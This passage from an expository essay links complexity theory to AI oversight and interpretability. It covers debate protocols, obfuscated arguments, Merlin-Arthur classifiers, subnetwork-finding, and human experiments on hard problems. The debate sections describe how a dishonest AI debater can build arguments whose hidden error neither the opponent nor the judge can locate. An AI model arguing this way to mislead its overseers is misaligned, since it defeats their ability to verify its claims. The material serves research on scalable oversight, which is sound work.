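3. If the colours are the same, the checker rejects the claim. Otherwise, they start again with a fresh random swap.

If the diagram has 100 lines and no valid colouring, at least one line joins two points of the same colour in every round. The checker has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding such a line each time, so a cheating prover's chance of going undetected for 2,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion. An honest prover reveals only two different random colours in each round. The checker could have produced the same record alone by picking pairs of different colours at random, so in this formal sense it learns nothing.

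Every problem in NP reduces to this colouring problem, so if one-way functions exist, every claim with a certificate has a zero-knowledge proof. In principle, a developer could prove that a secret set of weights produced a certain output, or that a recorded training run produced those weights. A regulator could then be sure that a training record belonged to a particular model and still know nothing about how the model worked.

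This is the clearest case of checking a claim without understanding why it is true. Many ordinary proofs also explain why a fact is true, but soundness doesn't require an explanation.

### Claims that nobody can state formally

The main limit of interactive proofs is that somebody must first write the claim as a statement about a definite program or circuit. "This network outputs 1 on this input" is such a statement, but "the contract that this model drafted is fair" and "these units detect sarcasm" are not, because nobody has a circuit that defines fairness or sarcasm.

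Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that theorems such as IP = PSPACE are false when computations can consult a black box. These theorems therefore don't cover a computation that asks a person whether a clause in a contract is fair, if the person is treated as a black box. The sum-check example shows why, since the original sum only involved inputs of 0 and 1 but the checker had to calculate g(5,7). A person can judge a contract stored as 0s and 1s, but has no answer for one in which some of the bits are 5s and 7s.

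*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using two AI systems that argue against each other in front of a human judge. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The other system, Bob, challenges the second number, which should be 10. Alice then has to split that half too, and after about seven rounds she is left claiming that a single number, say 91, is prime. The judge only has to check that 91 = 7 × 13.

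If both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by judging their debate, and the result still holds if the judge is a black box. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. They stress that debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can establish for a particular setting.

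Perfect play may require exponential time. In the doubly efficient version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that for a computation of T steps, an honest debater needs only about T·log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. (If human answers vary at random, the computation must also not be too sensitive to small changes in their probabilities.)

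This requires an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end, and a debater who can write it all out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be far too long to write down, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters could then explore only a small part of it, as Alice and Bob did with the primes.

### Obfuscated arguments

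Bob could refute Alice because he knew which half contained the error. Suppose instead that Alice claims a number x is prime when it is the product of two huge secret primes. A fast test shows Bob that x isn't prime. Alice divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without finding a factor, and the security of widely used encryption depends on this being infeasible. If he picks a range at random each time Alice splits the previous one, the judge will almost certainly end up checking a true statement.

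Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. They encountered the problem in 2020 in experiments where people debated questions, many of them about physics, before human judges. A dishonest debater would pick a subclaim that sounded relevant but was about as likely to be false as true, argue that it supported the wrong answer, and repeat this many times. The resulting argument contained a fatal error that neither side could find.

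An honest debater with a long argument can end up in the same position, with the opponent saying there must be a mistake somewhere even though every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to recognize the trick with prime numbers, but they found no way to tell honest from dishonest arguments in the physics debates. They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only claims in MA, the class of problems with certificates that a randomized checker can confirm. In the worst case, then, a debate lets the judge verify no more than a certificate would.

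*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, rather than find the error. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error. With four ranges, one of which hides the factor, Bob can give each of her claims a 75 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and his estimate will be off by only 25 points. If she splits that range into four and hides the error again, he will be off by about 6 points.

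The paper proves that Bob can always keep Alice's average gain from a false argument small with only moderately more computation than she uses. But his work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can put forward only a few at a time. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

Bob could also give low estimates for the steps of a true argument. So an honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose that 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works, and each of the 400 has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. At least 100 of them must be wrong to overturn the majority, and the chance of this is at most 4 per cent, however the errors are related. But a proof with 400 steps that all have to be right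 could be almost certain to fail if each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

### One prover and a robust computation

Debate also assumes that the two systems are equally capable and one is telling the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and return to a single prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that a single prover can't work for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every one of the black box's answers, the checker has to check them all.

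Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. If a review depends on 100,000 human judgements and its conclusion would stay the same if any 1 per cent of them changed, the checker needs on the order of 100 human judgements. They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

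Robustness and stability both exclude arguments in which one wrong step changes the conclusion. Mathematical proofs and most computer programs are like this, but sum-check can handle them because every step is formal. The difficult case is a long argument that depends on human judgement and can fail at a single step. Both papers on doubly efficient protocols use legal contracts as an example, and a misplaced comma in a contract has cost companies millions. None of these theorems guarantees that an honest party will win such a case unless a debater can write out the whole argument.

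### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Competition between provers can also produce explanations. In Irving and colleagues' small experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues develop a related idea in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022). A classifier called Arthur receives only a small part of each input and can decline to answer. A helper called Merlin picks parts that lead Arthur to the right answer, and an opponent called Morgana picks parts that might lead it to a wrong one.

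Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on a meaningless code. Merlin might show a patch of sky from the left of the picture for every cat and one from the right for every dog, and Arthur would always be right even though the patch explained nothing. Morgana can break this code by showing a patch from the right of a cat picture. If Merlin nearly always succeeds and Morgana nearly always fails, then under certain assumptions about the data, the parts Merlin picks must be evidence for the answer.

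This avoids some of the earlier hardness results because it doesn't require finding the smallest possible explanation. In *Interactive Classification 5*, Wäldchen recommends searching with any method that seems to work, then measuring how often Merlin and Morgana succeed. Labelled pictures take the place of a formal definition of a cat. As with any test on examples, the result may not hold for pictures of a different kind.

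The strength of the guarantee depends on how capable Morgana is. Wäldchen's example is a company that wants to hide that its hiring software uses gender or race. An auditor can train a separate Morgana to look for a hidden code, but needs about as much computing power as the company to be confident of finding one.

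## Whether trained networks are among the hard cases

The proofs that explanations are hard to find use networks built for the purpose. One has a unit for each person in a group and one for each pair of acquaintances. Another outputs 1 exactly when every street in a town has a guard at one or both ends. Training gradually changes a network's weights to reduce its errors on examples, and there is no obvious reason for it to produce networks like these. Someone can therefore accept every hardness theorem and still expect trained networks to be easy to analyze.

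### Satisfiability solvers

Satisfiability is NP-complete, but engineers solve very large instances of it every day. A modern solver guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the guesses that led to it. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not a or b" and "not a or not b". If the solver guesses that a is true, b has to be both true and false, so the solver adds the clause "not a". With a million variables, that clause eliminates 2^999,999 combinations of values.

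Chip designers use such solvers on formulas with more than a million variables. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle the open question of whether one can colour each positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof that it is impossible takes up about 200 terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read, though a computer can check it.

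The same programs can fail on much smaller formulas, so a formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. The formula about pigeons and holes from the first section is already too hard for a standard solver when there are a few dozen pigeons. Random formulas with three-option clauses are hardest when they have about 4.3 clauses per variable, where formulas with and without solutions are about equally common. Solvers can fail on these formulas even when they have fewer than a thousand variables.

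Nobody fully understands why the formulas from industry are so much easier to solve. One plausible reason is that they describe chips and programs that engineers designed in separate parts, with few connections between them. Nobody designed the inside of a trained network, so the solvers' success with chips is only weak evidence that trained networks are easy cases too.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how much a known structure can help. It examines which inputs a system can ignore without changing any of its decisions. Checking this for even one input is coNP-complete when the system is given as a Boolean circuit. Simas nevertheless answers the question for a program that classifies images of digits. The program reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion possible images.

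The program is a decision tree, and each leaf gives one verdict for all images whose block values lie in certain ranges. Dropping a block changes a decision exactly when two leaves with different verdicts have overlapping ranges in every block we keep, because two images that need different verdicts would then look the same. We can therefore compare pairs of leaves instead of searching through billions of images.

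Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every decision on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary on all possible images, so an auditor who relied on the test images would have dropped four blocks too many. A neural network has no list of leaves to compare, so its auditor would first have to find some structure that serves the same purpose.

### What gradient training can find

Some functions may be so hard to learn that training never produces networks that compute them. The best-studied example is parity. Someone secretly picks a subset of n input bits, and the output is 1 when an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1. The learner receives random inputs with their correct outputs.

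Ordinary algebra finds the secret subset easily. As *The subset parity learning problem* explains, each example gives one equation about the subset, and about 2n examples are enough to solve for it. For 30 bits, that means about 60 examples and tens of thousands of arithmetic steps.

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the average error on the examples. With a 30-bit parity, this direction contains almost no information about the secret subset:

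1. Write the outputs as +1 and −1, and measure the error by its square. The part of a weight's update that depends on the secret subset is proportional to the average of h(x)·g(x) over the inputs x. Here h is the parity function, and g(x) is how strongly the weight affects the network's output for x.
2. There are 2^30 parity functions on 30 bits, about 1.07 billion. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A version of Pythagoras's theorem then applies: if we square the average of h(x)·g(x) for every parity function h and add up the results, we get the average of g².
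3. If g has a typical size of 1, the squares add up to 1. For a typical parity function, the square is therefore about 1/2^30, and the signal is about 1/2^15, or 1/32,768.
4. An average over N random examples has a random error of about 1/√N. The signal stands out only when N is about 2^30, so the learner needs about a billion examples.

Each additional bit doubles this number. For 100 bits, gradient descent would need about 10^30 examples, while algebra needs 200. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks on parities of increasing length. At about 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

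The same arithmetic gives a lower bound for a much larger group of methods. In the 1990s, Michael Kearns studied learning algorithms that receive no individual examples. They can only request averages over the data, called statistical queries, and each answer may be off by some tolerance. The squares of a query's correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1, so if the tolerance is 1/1,000, a query can have a correlation above it with at most a million of them. All the others may produce the same uninformative answer, so each query rules out at most a million candidates. The algorithm therefore needs about a thousand queries for 30 bits and about 10^24 for 100 bits. This bound doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture.

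*The subset parity learning problem* also describes the difficulty as a lack of intermediate steps. A learner that has found 29 of 30 relevant bits still predicts the output correctly only half the time, so it gets no reward for being nearly right. Parities of a few bits are much easier, and networks do learn them. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, which raises the typical signal to about 1/64. A language model might also solve a long parity by writing out the equations in its answer, but it would be using algebra it had read about rather than anything it learned from training on parity examples.

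These bounds exclude some functions that are awkward to explain, such as long parities, whose smallest sufficient reasons contain every relevant input. But a function can be easy to learn and still hard to explain. The guard network for a town with 100 junctions is an example. If guards stand everywhere except at two junctions, the output is 0 exactly when a street joins those two. There are 4,950 pairs of junctions, so 4,950 well-chosen examples are enough to determine the whole map. Yet finding the fewest changes that turn a town without guards into a fully guarded one is still NP-hard for such networks in general.

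The clique network is an even clearer case, since two examples are enough to learn that it copies its input. The bounds on learning concern the function a network computes, not which of its units are dispensable.

### Networks that imitate other learners

In *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon prove that gradient descent, on a suitably built network of polynomial size, can learn any class of functions that some efficient method can learn. This makes it very unlikely that anyone could prove that everything gradient descent produces is easy to analyze.

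The construction makes the network run the other method. Some of the weights serve as memory, and the starting values of the rest encode the method's steps. Each training example changes the memory weights by a controlled amount, so they record what the method would have recorded. To learn a parity, such a network in effect collects equations and solves them. The result still holds if every update contains a small random error.

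This doesn't contradict the bound for statistical queries, because the network learns from one example at a time rather than from averages. Abbe and Sandon show that the network loses this ability if each update averages over a large enough batch of examples. *The subset parity learning problem* therefore overstates the failure in claiming that it applies to any polynomial-size network under ordinary gradient training. The failure applies when the updates carry only averaged, noisy information.

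The guard function has an efficient learner, so gradient descent can produce a network that computes it. Therefore, unless P = NP, no theorem can show that minimum-change questions are easy for every network gradient descent produces. In practice, though, developers start with random weights rather than a network wired up as a computer, average gradients over batches, and use a few standard designs. If trained networks are easier to analyze than networks in general, the reason must lie in these details or in the data, and so far only measurements can show whether it does.

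### Subnetworks in language models

Interpretability researchers have identified subnetworks that seem to carry out particular tasks in small language models. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six of them. Two came from models that engineers had compiled from a known program, so the right answer was certain. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers:

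- Indirect objects. After "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has to continue with "Mary".
- Greater than. After "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the same model has to give a number above 73.
- Induction. A very small transformer has to repeat a pattern it has seen earlier in the text.
- Docstrings. Another very small transformer has to name the next variable in the documentation of a program.

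The experimenters ran three strict tests on each subnetwork. Equivalence requires that the subnetwork and the full model outperform each other about equally often. Independence requires that removing the subnetwork leave the rest of the model with no information about the task, so that its performance is unrelated to the full model's. Minimality requires that the subnetwork have no unnecessary connections. As a baseline, the experimenters added random paths to the subnetwork and measured the effect of removing a connection from them, since such a connection is almost certainly useless.

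The two compiled subnetworks behaved as expected. None of the four from trained models passed the equivalence test. The induction subnetwork passed the other two tests, the docstring subnetwork passed only minimality, and the two from GPT-2 small failed all three. About half of the connections in the greater-than subnetwork and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object subnetwork could be removed without making either subnetwork less faithful.

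Both subnetworks from GPT-2 small were still significantly more faithful than random subnetworks containing 90 per cent of the model. The tests are also strict enough that a useful approximation can fail them. People had found these subnetworks largely by hand, so the results are better evidence of what the methods of the time could achieve than of what a thorough search could find.

Later work has greatly reduced the computation this search needs. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record the activity of a model's components on many inputs. For each component, they look for a few earlier components whose weighted sum predicts its activity, with a penalty that removes weak links. The leading previous method needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the model for every input, while this one needs only the recorded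 activity.

The new method relies on correlations between activities. It was about as accurate as earlier methods on 16 synthetic cases with known subnetworks and on the indirect-object task, and it took a fraction of the time. Yin and colleagues have applied it to models with up to 9 billion weights. They acknowledge that it lacks the guarantees offered by methods that directly search for a faithful subnetwork.

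### Certified subnetworks in image classifiers

A subnetwork can match the full network on every test image but differ when a few pixels change slightly. Hadad and colleagues measured how often this happens. They deleted components from a whole network one at a time, keeping each deletion if the output scores stayed within a fixed tolerance. In one version, they checked this on sample images. In the other, a verification program had to prove it for every possible image within a small distance of the samples. They ran each version 100 times on four standard sets of images.

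| Images | Average size (sampled / certified) | Average time in seconds (sampled / certified) | Sampled subnetworks that hold for the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 | 46.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 | 9.5% |

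Sizes are in single units for the digit images and in filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) for the other images. Every certified subnetwork is guaranteed to hold for the whole region. The certified subnetworks are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so these networks did contain small, faithful subnetworks that the sampling method usually missed. Finding them took thousands of times as long as sampling.

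A second experiment varied the activity of the deleted components instead of the image. Subnetworks found by setting this activity to zero, or to its average, held in 33 to 63 per cent of cases. For the handwritten digits, the certified subnetworks were also smaller, averaging 17 units compared with 20 and 19.

Hadad and colleagues also searched for the smallest faithful subnetwork, which is NP-hard to find in general. Their method looks for blocking sets, groups of components from which every faithful subnetwork must include at least one. Suppose that {a}, {b, c} and {c, d} are blocking sets. The smallest set with a component from each is {a, c}, so every faithful subnetwork has at least two components. If {a, c} is faithful, it is provably the smallest.

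Choosing the fewest components from many such groups is also an NP-complete problem, but a solver related to those for satisfiability often solves it quickly. The experimenters considered only blocking sets with at most three components. In some runs, this was enough to prove that the subnetwork from step-by-step deletion was the smallest possible. This is the best direct evidence that a question from the hardness theorems can be easy on trained networks, though these networks are small and current verification programs cannot handle the largest models.

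### Proofs about small transformers

A proof about what a trained network does can measure how well someone understands it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is and requires no understanding. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works, for instance that it attends most to the largest number and copies it.

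The researchers wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism guaranteed a higher accuracy. The main obstacle was a large number of small deviations from the mechanism with no visible pattern, because a proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction. If there are 100 deviations of up to 0.01 each, the proof must allow for a total of 1, although deviations with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1.

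Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross continued this work in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). Their networks had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs, few enough to try every one. A proof based on their explanation ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee, so the better explanation turned an apparent failure into a partial success. However, a threefold speedup is modest on such a small problem.

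### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks in the family ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and have to give the position of the second-largest.

The smallest network in this family takes two numbers as input and has 10 weights. It is wrong in about one in 13,000 cases. Its output depends on which of two scores is larger. The possible inputs fall into six regions, and in each region the difference between the scores is a weighted difference of the two numbers. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the numbers should have equal weight, but their weights differ by about one part in 2,000, which causes the errors. ARC used these facts to calculate the error rate with a handful of operations, whereas sampling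 would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also has a test for full understanding, called surprise accounting, which counts in bits the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. For the smallest network, ARC checked 14 facts about the signs and sizes of weights, each with two possible outcomes, for 14 bits. Four comparisons in the regions add 4 bits, and two near-equalities, each to within one part in 2^11, add 22, for a total of about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and judges that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

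The network for three numbers has 32 weights and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC believes that it more or less understands this one too, using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The understanding was good enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

The network for ten numbers has 16 internal units and 432 weights, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC has put substantial effort into explaining it, without success. Five of the units are fairly clear. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest exceeds it. After 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 2.0, for example, the first holds about 1.2 and the second about 0.8. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and the small errors in each approximate description add up. ARC can build a network by hand that reaches 99 per cent, but it needs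 22 units and doesn't explain the trained one.

ARC has challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random sampling does, and would consider success on such networks a major breakthrough. Some readers have since made progress. One found a simple formula that describes the activity of several units well. It uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. But much of this progress comes from watching the network run, and ARC wants the same facts derived from the weights.

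This failure is striking because the network is so small. The hardness of finding subnetworks can't explain it, since sixteen units have only 65,536 subsets and a computer can try them all. Researchers lack a good description of what the units do together, and no hardness theorem about selecting units applies to that problem.

### Single prompts in a large model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles single prompts. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute whose units tend to respond to recognizable concepts, then drew a graph of how these units influence one another and the output. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates units for Texas, which help activate units for Austin.

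*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that these graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then, a graph covers only part of the computation, and people needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers chose the prompts and judged which results were satisfying, so the figure doesn't measure how often the method would succeed in ordinary use. Explaining one prompt also does little to explain others, whereas the subnetworks that Yin and colleagues look for are meant to cover a whole task.

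### What the failures are evidence for

Adolfi and colleagues think experimental results fit their hardness theorems. They consider a well-known automated method that deletes components one at a time when doing so changes the output little. They argue that because the method runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find minimal subnetworks but well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which may contain many useless units. This would explain why researchers often find subnetworks that are too large, that fail on new inputs, and whose quality varies greatly between tasks.

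The observations fit this account, but an immature method would produce the same ones. Polynomial running time only prevents a method from succeeding on every network, and satisfiability solvers often succeed without a guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues also write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis "captures a lower bound on real-world complexity". But the worst case is by definition an upper bound on the work the best general method needs for any network of a given size. Experiments with fast methods don't show how much work trained networks require.

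Other researchers attribute more of the difficulty to current methods. ARC thinks the field has spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complicated networks, partly because people have been unsure what a full understanding would be. Hadad and colleagues expect their approach to reach larger networks as verification programs improve. The certified subnetworks for image classifiers support this view, since a more careful method found what the quick one had missed. But the careful method took up to 90 minutes on average for networks that are tiny by current standards, and nobody knows how this time grows with network size.

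A language model may also have no small part that carries out a given task faithfully, or it may have many such parts and no basis for choosing among them. In either case, more computing time or a better search would not help. An exhaustive search of small networks trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of two units each, found several different subnetworks that were right on all four inputs. Testing the subnetworks on noisy or unusual inputs did not single one out.

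The most informative experiment for telling these explanations apart would run an exact method, such as the one with blocking sets, on trained networks of increasing size, and compare the running times with those for networks of the same shape that have shuffled weights or a hidden clique. If the time grows as fast for trained networks as for those with a hidden clique, trained networks are probably hard cases, at least for that method. Showing that they are hard more generally would require the same result from several unrelated methods, because a problem can be hard for one method and easy for another. The pigeonhole formula, for example, is hard for one kind of solver but easy for a program that can count. If the time grows slowly, the earlier failures were due to the methods.

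If the gap between the size of the smallest known faithful subnetwork and the proven lower limit stays small as networks grow, search is finding subnetworks close to the smallest possible. If the lower limit approaches the size of the whole network, small faithful subnetworks don't exist, and researchers need another kind of explanation.

The test for the 432-weight network is whether an explanation of it carries over to similar networks. ARC has published five more with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. If a method that explains one of them also explains the others with little extra work, and then works on somewhat larger networks, the present failure was due to the techniques used. If every network takes months of new work, complexity theory would still not have predicted it, but the practical outlook for large models would be about as bad as the pessimists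 claim.

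## Experiments on how far people can follow computations

Even if a search program found a small, faithful subnetwork in a language model, somebody would still have to follow what the subnetwork does. The complexity-theory argument that networks can be incomprehensible assumes that people have the same kind of limits as the machines in the theorems. Psychologists have debated this assumption in general terms and tested parts of it on volunteers.

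### The tractable cognition thesis

Many theories in psychology describe a mental ability as a function, such as one that turns observations into the best explanation for them. Some of these functions are NP-hard to compute. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) examines the principle that computational tractability constrains human cognitive capacities, because brains have limited resources. If the principle is true, a theory in which people routinely solve an NP-hard problem at a glance must be wrong or incomplete.

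The thesis has two versions. Under P-Cognition, people can only have abilities that correspond to polynomial-time functions. FPT-Cognition also allows fixed-parameter tractable functions, as long as the quantity that makes computation time grow very quickly stays small in ordinary life. For example, people could have the ability to place guards at a town's junctions under FPT-Cognition if the town needs only a few guards, but not under P-Cognition. *Tractability and the computational mind* surveys research on rule learning, language and social reasoning, and finds several cases where P-Cognition fails and FPT-Cognition holds up. In one case of social reasoning, the difficulty people had didn't match the computational complexity of the task.

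Like the hardness theorems, both versions concern general abilities and not what someone can understand about one particular network.

Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the objection that complexity classes describe growth without limit and so reveal little about a finite mind. The same problem arises with chess on an ordinary board. But the difference between the classes can matter even at modest sizes. A brain that carried out 10^14 useful steps a second would still need about 400 million years to go through every subset of 100 items. Ten items have only 1,024 subsets, and at that size the complexity class is almost no guide to how hard the task is. Van Rooij (2018) quotes a related demand by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues that a model's computations must be tractable in the world people live in, "not only in the small world of an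 experiment".

Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) reject another objection, that people avoid intractability because they don't compute hard functions and only behave as if they did. Anyone whose answers always matched those of an NP-hard function would have solved the hard problem, by whatever means. Whether it is easier to match the answers only approximately depends on the problem. A polynomial-time method can get within 1 per cent of the best solution to some NP-hard problems, but other problems, such as finding the smallest probabilistic reason behind a decision, are hard even to approximate.

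People might also rely on shortcuts that evolution has tuned to their surroundings. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) consider three such proposals: that people take into account the effort of thinking, that they have a toolbox of simple rules, and that the mind consists of many specialized modules. They argue that each proposal moves the hard problem to evolution, which has to find the right shortcuts. For neural networks, this argument seems even stronger, because humans did not evolve to read weights.

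### Search problems in the laboratory

The review *Uncertainty and computational complexity* calls it "basically an open empirical question" whether the complexity that theorists measure affects human decisions. Researchers can test this by giving people small instances of NP-hard problems.

*How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) describes an experiment in which 20 people tried to solve the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. They got two attempts at each of eight instances, with up to four minutes per attempt. Each instance had 10 to 12 items, and a computer added up the weights and values. Participants found the best set in 37.4 per cent of attempts. They tried only about 14 sets, and a random search of that many would have succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. The success rate ranged from under 3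 per cent on the hardest instance to 74 per cent on the easiest.

The participants seem much better at finding approximate solutions. The average set they submitted was worth 97.4 per cent of the best one. But a randomly filled bag was worth 85.3 per cent, and the knapsack problem is one of the NP-hard problems that are easy to approximate, so the result can't show that people approximate well when approximation is also hard.

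Participants tended to pick the items with the most value for their weight first. This rule alone gives the best set for some instances. Others require first picking one or more items by trying the possibilities, and people succeeded less often the more items they had to pick this way. The few who found the best set often found it quickly, but they appeared not to realize that they had. One would expect this from the distinction between NP and coNP, since a good set is easy to check, but knowing that it is the best requires ruling out every other set.

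In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (2022), Franco, Doroc and colleagues asked whether the same measures of hardness work for different problems. They gave 24 people satisfiability problems and 23 people travelling salesman problems, and compared the results with an earlier knapsack experiment. Every problem was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a route through all 20 cities could be shorter than a given limit. For satisfiability, each clause was shown as a light bulb with three switches under it, and participants had to decide whether all the bulbs could be on at once.

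The first measure was how tightly a problem constrains its solutions. Random formulas with five variables almost always have a solution if there are two clauses per variable, and almost never if there are seven. About half have a solution at 4.8 clauses per variable, and formulas at this halfway point were the hardest for both people and solvers. The odds of a correct answer near each problem's halfway point were about a fifth of the odds away from it for satisfiability, an eighth for the travelling salesman and a quarter for the knapsack.

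A second measure, the difference between the limit and the length of the best route, applies to single instances. If the best route is 990 kilometres long, a limit of 1,000 makes the question hard and a limit of 1,500 makes it easy. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy between instances this difference explains.

| Task | Size | Time limit | Correct answers | Variation explained |
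|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 74% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 47% |
| Satisfiability | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | 17% |

The measure is less informative for satisfiability because every formula with a solution gets the value zero. Franco and colleagues also found signs that participants ruled out whole groups of possibilities by reasoning, as satisfiability solvers do, rather than only trying them one by one. Performance varied with the measures of hardness even on some problems without a solution, which someone who only tried combinations would find about equally hard.

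This is good evidence that the same instances tend to be hard for people and for computers. But all instances of a task had the same size, so the experiment did not measure how difficulty grows with size, which is what complexity classes describe. A formula with five variables has only 32 possible settings. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people succeeded less often with more items, but comparing 10 items with 12 can't show whether difficulty grows exponentially.

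### Learning rules from examples

The theorems about short descriptions also raise the question of whether people find things with short descriptions easier. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested this with pictures of amoebas that differed in three or four features, such as the shape and size of their nuclei. A logical rule determined which ones belonged to a species. Participants saw all the amoebas sorted into members and non-members for 10 to 20 seconds, then had to sort them one at a time from memory.

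Feldman measured a rule's complexity by the length of its shortest formula, counting each appearance of a feature, so the lender's rule "x1 AND (x2 OR x3)" has length three. This is a version of Kolmogorov complexity for a very limited language. In the experiment, 215 people learned rules of 41 types. They did worse as the formula got longer. Performance was also better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance.

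The result also seemed to explain a much older experiment. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had compared the six types of rule that pick out four of the eight combinations of three features. People found the first type easiest, then the second, then the next three, which were about equally hard, and then the sixth. Feldman gives the lengths of their formulas as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, a perfect match. (The sixth type is the parity of three features, a small version of the function that defeats gradient training when it involves many bits.)

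However, the match is partly an accident. Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, so Feldman used shortcuts, and some of his formulas are longer than necessary. For example, the third type picks out the combinations 000, 001, 010 and 101. The formula "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)" describes these with a length of four, so this type ties with the second, although people found it harder. The fourth type has a formula of length five. With these shorter formulas, the easiest and hardest types still rank first and last, but the types in between no longer match people's results exactly.

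Later researchers have proposed other measures:

- Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, use minimum description length, which in general counts both the length of a rule and the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. They report that it accounts well for how people learn both regular and very irregular categories.
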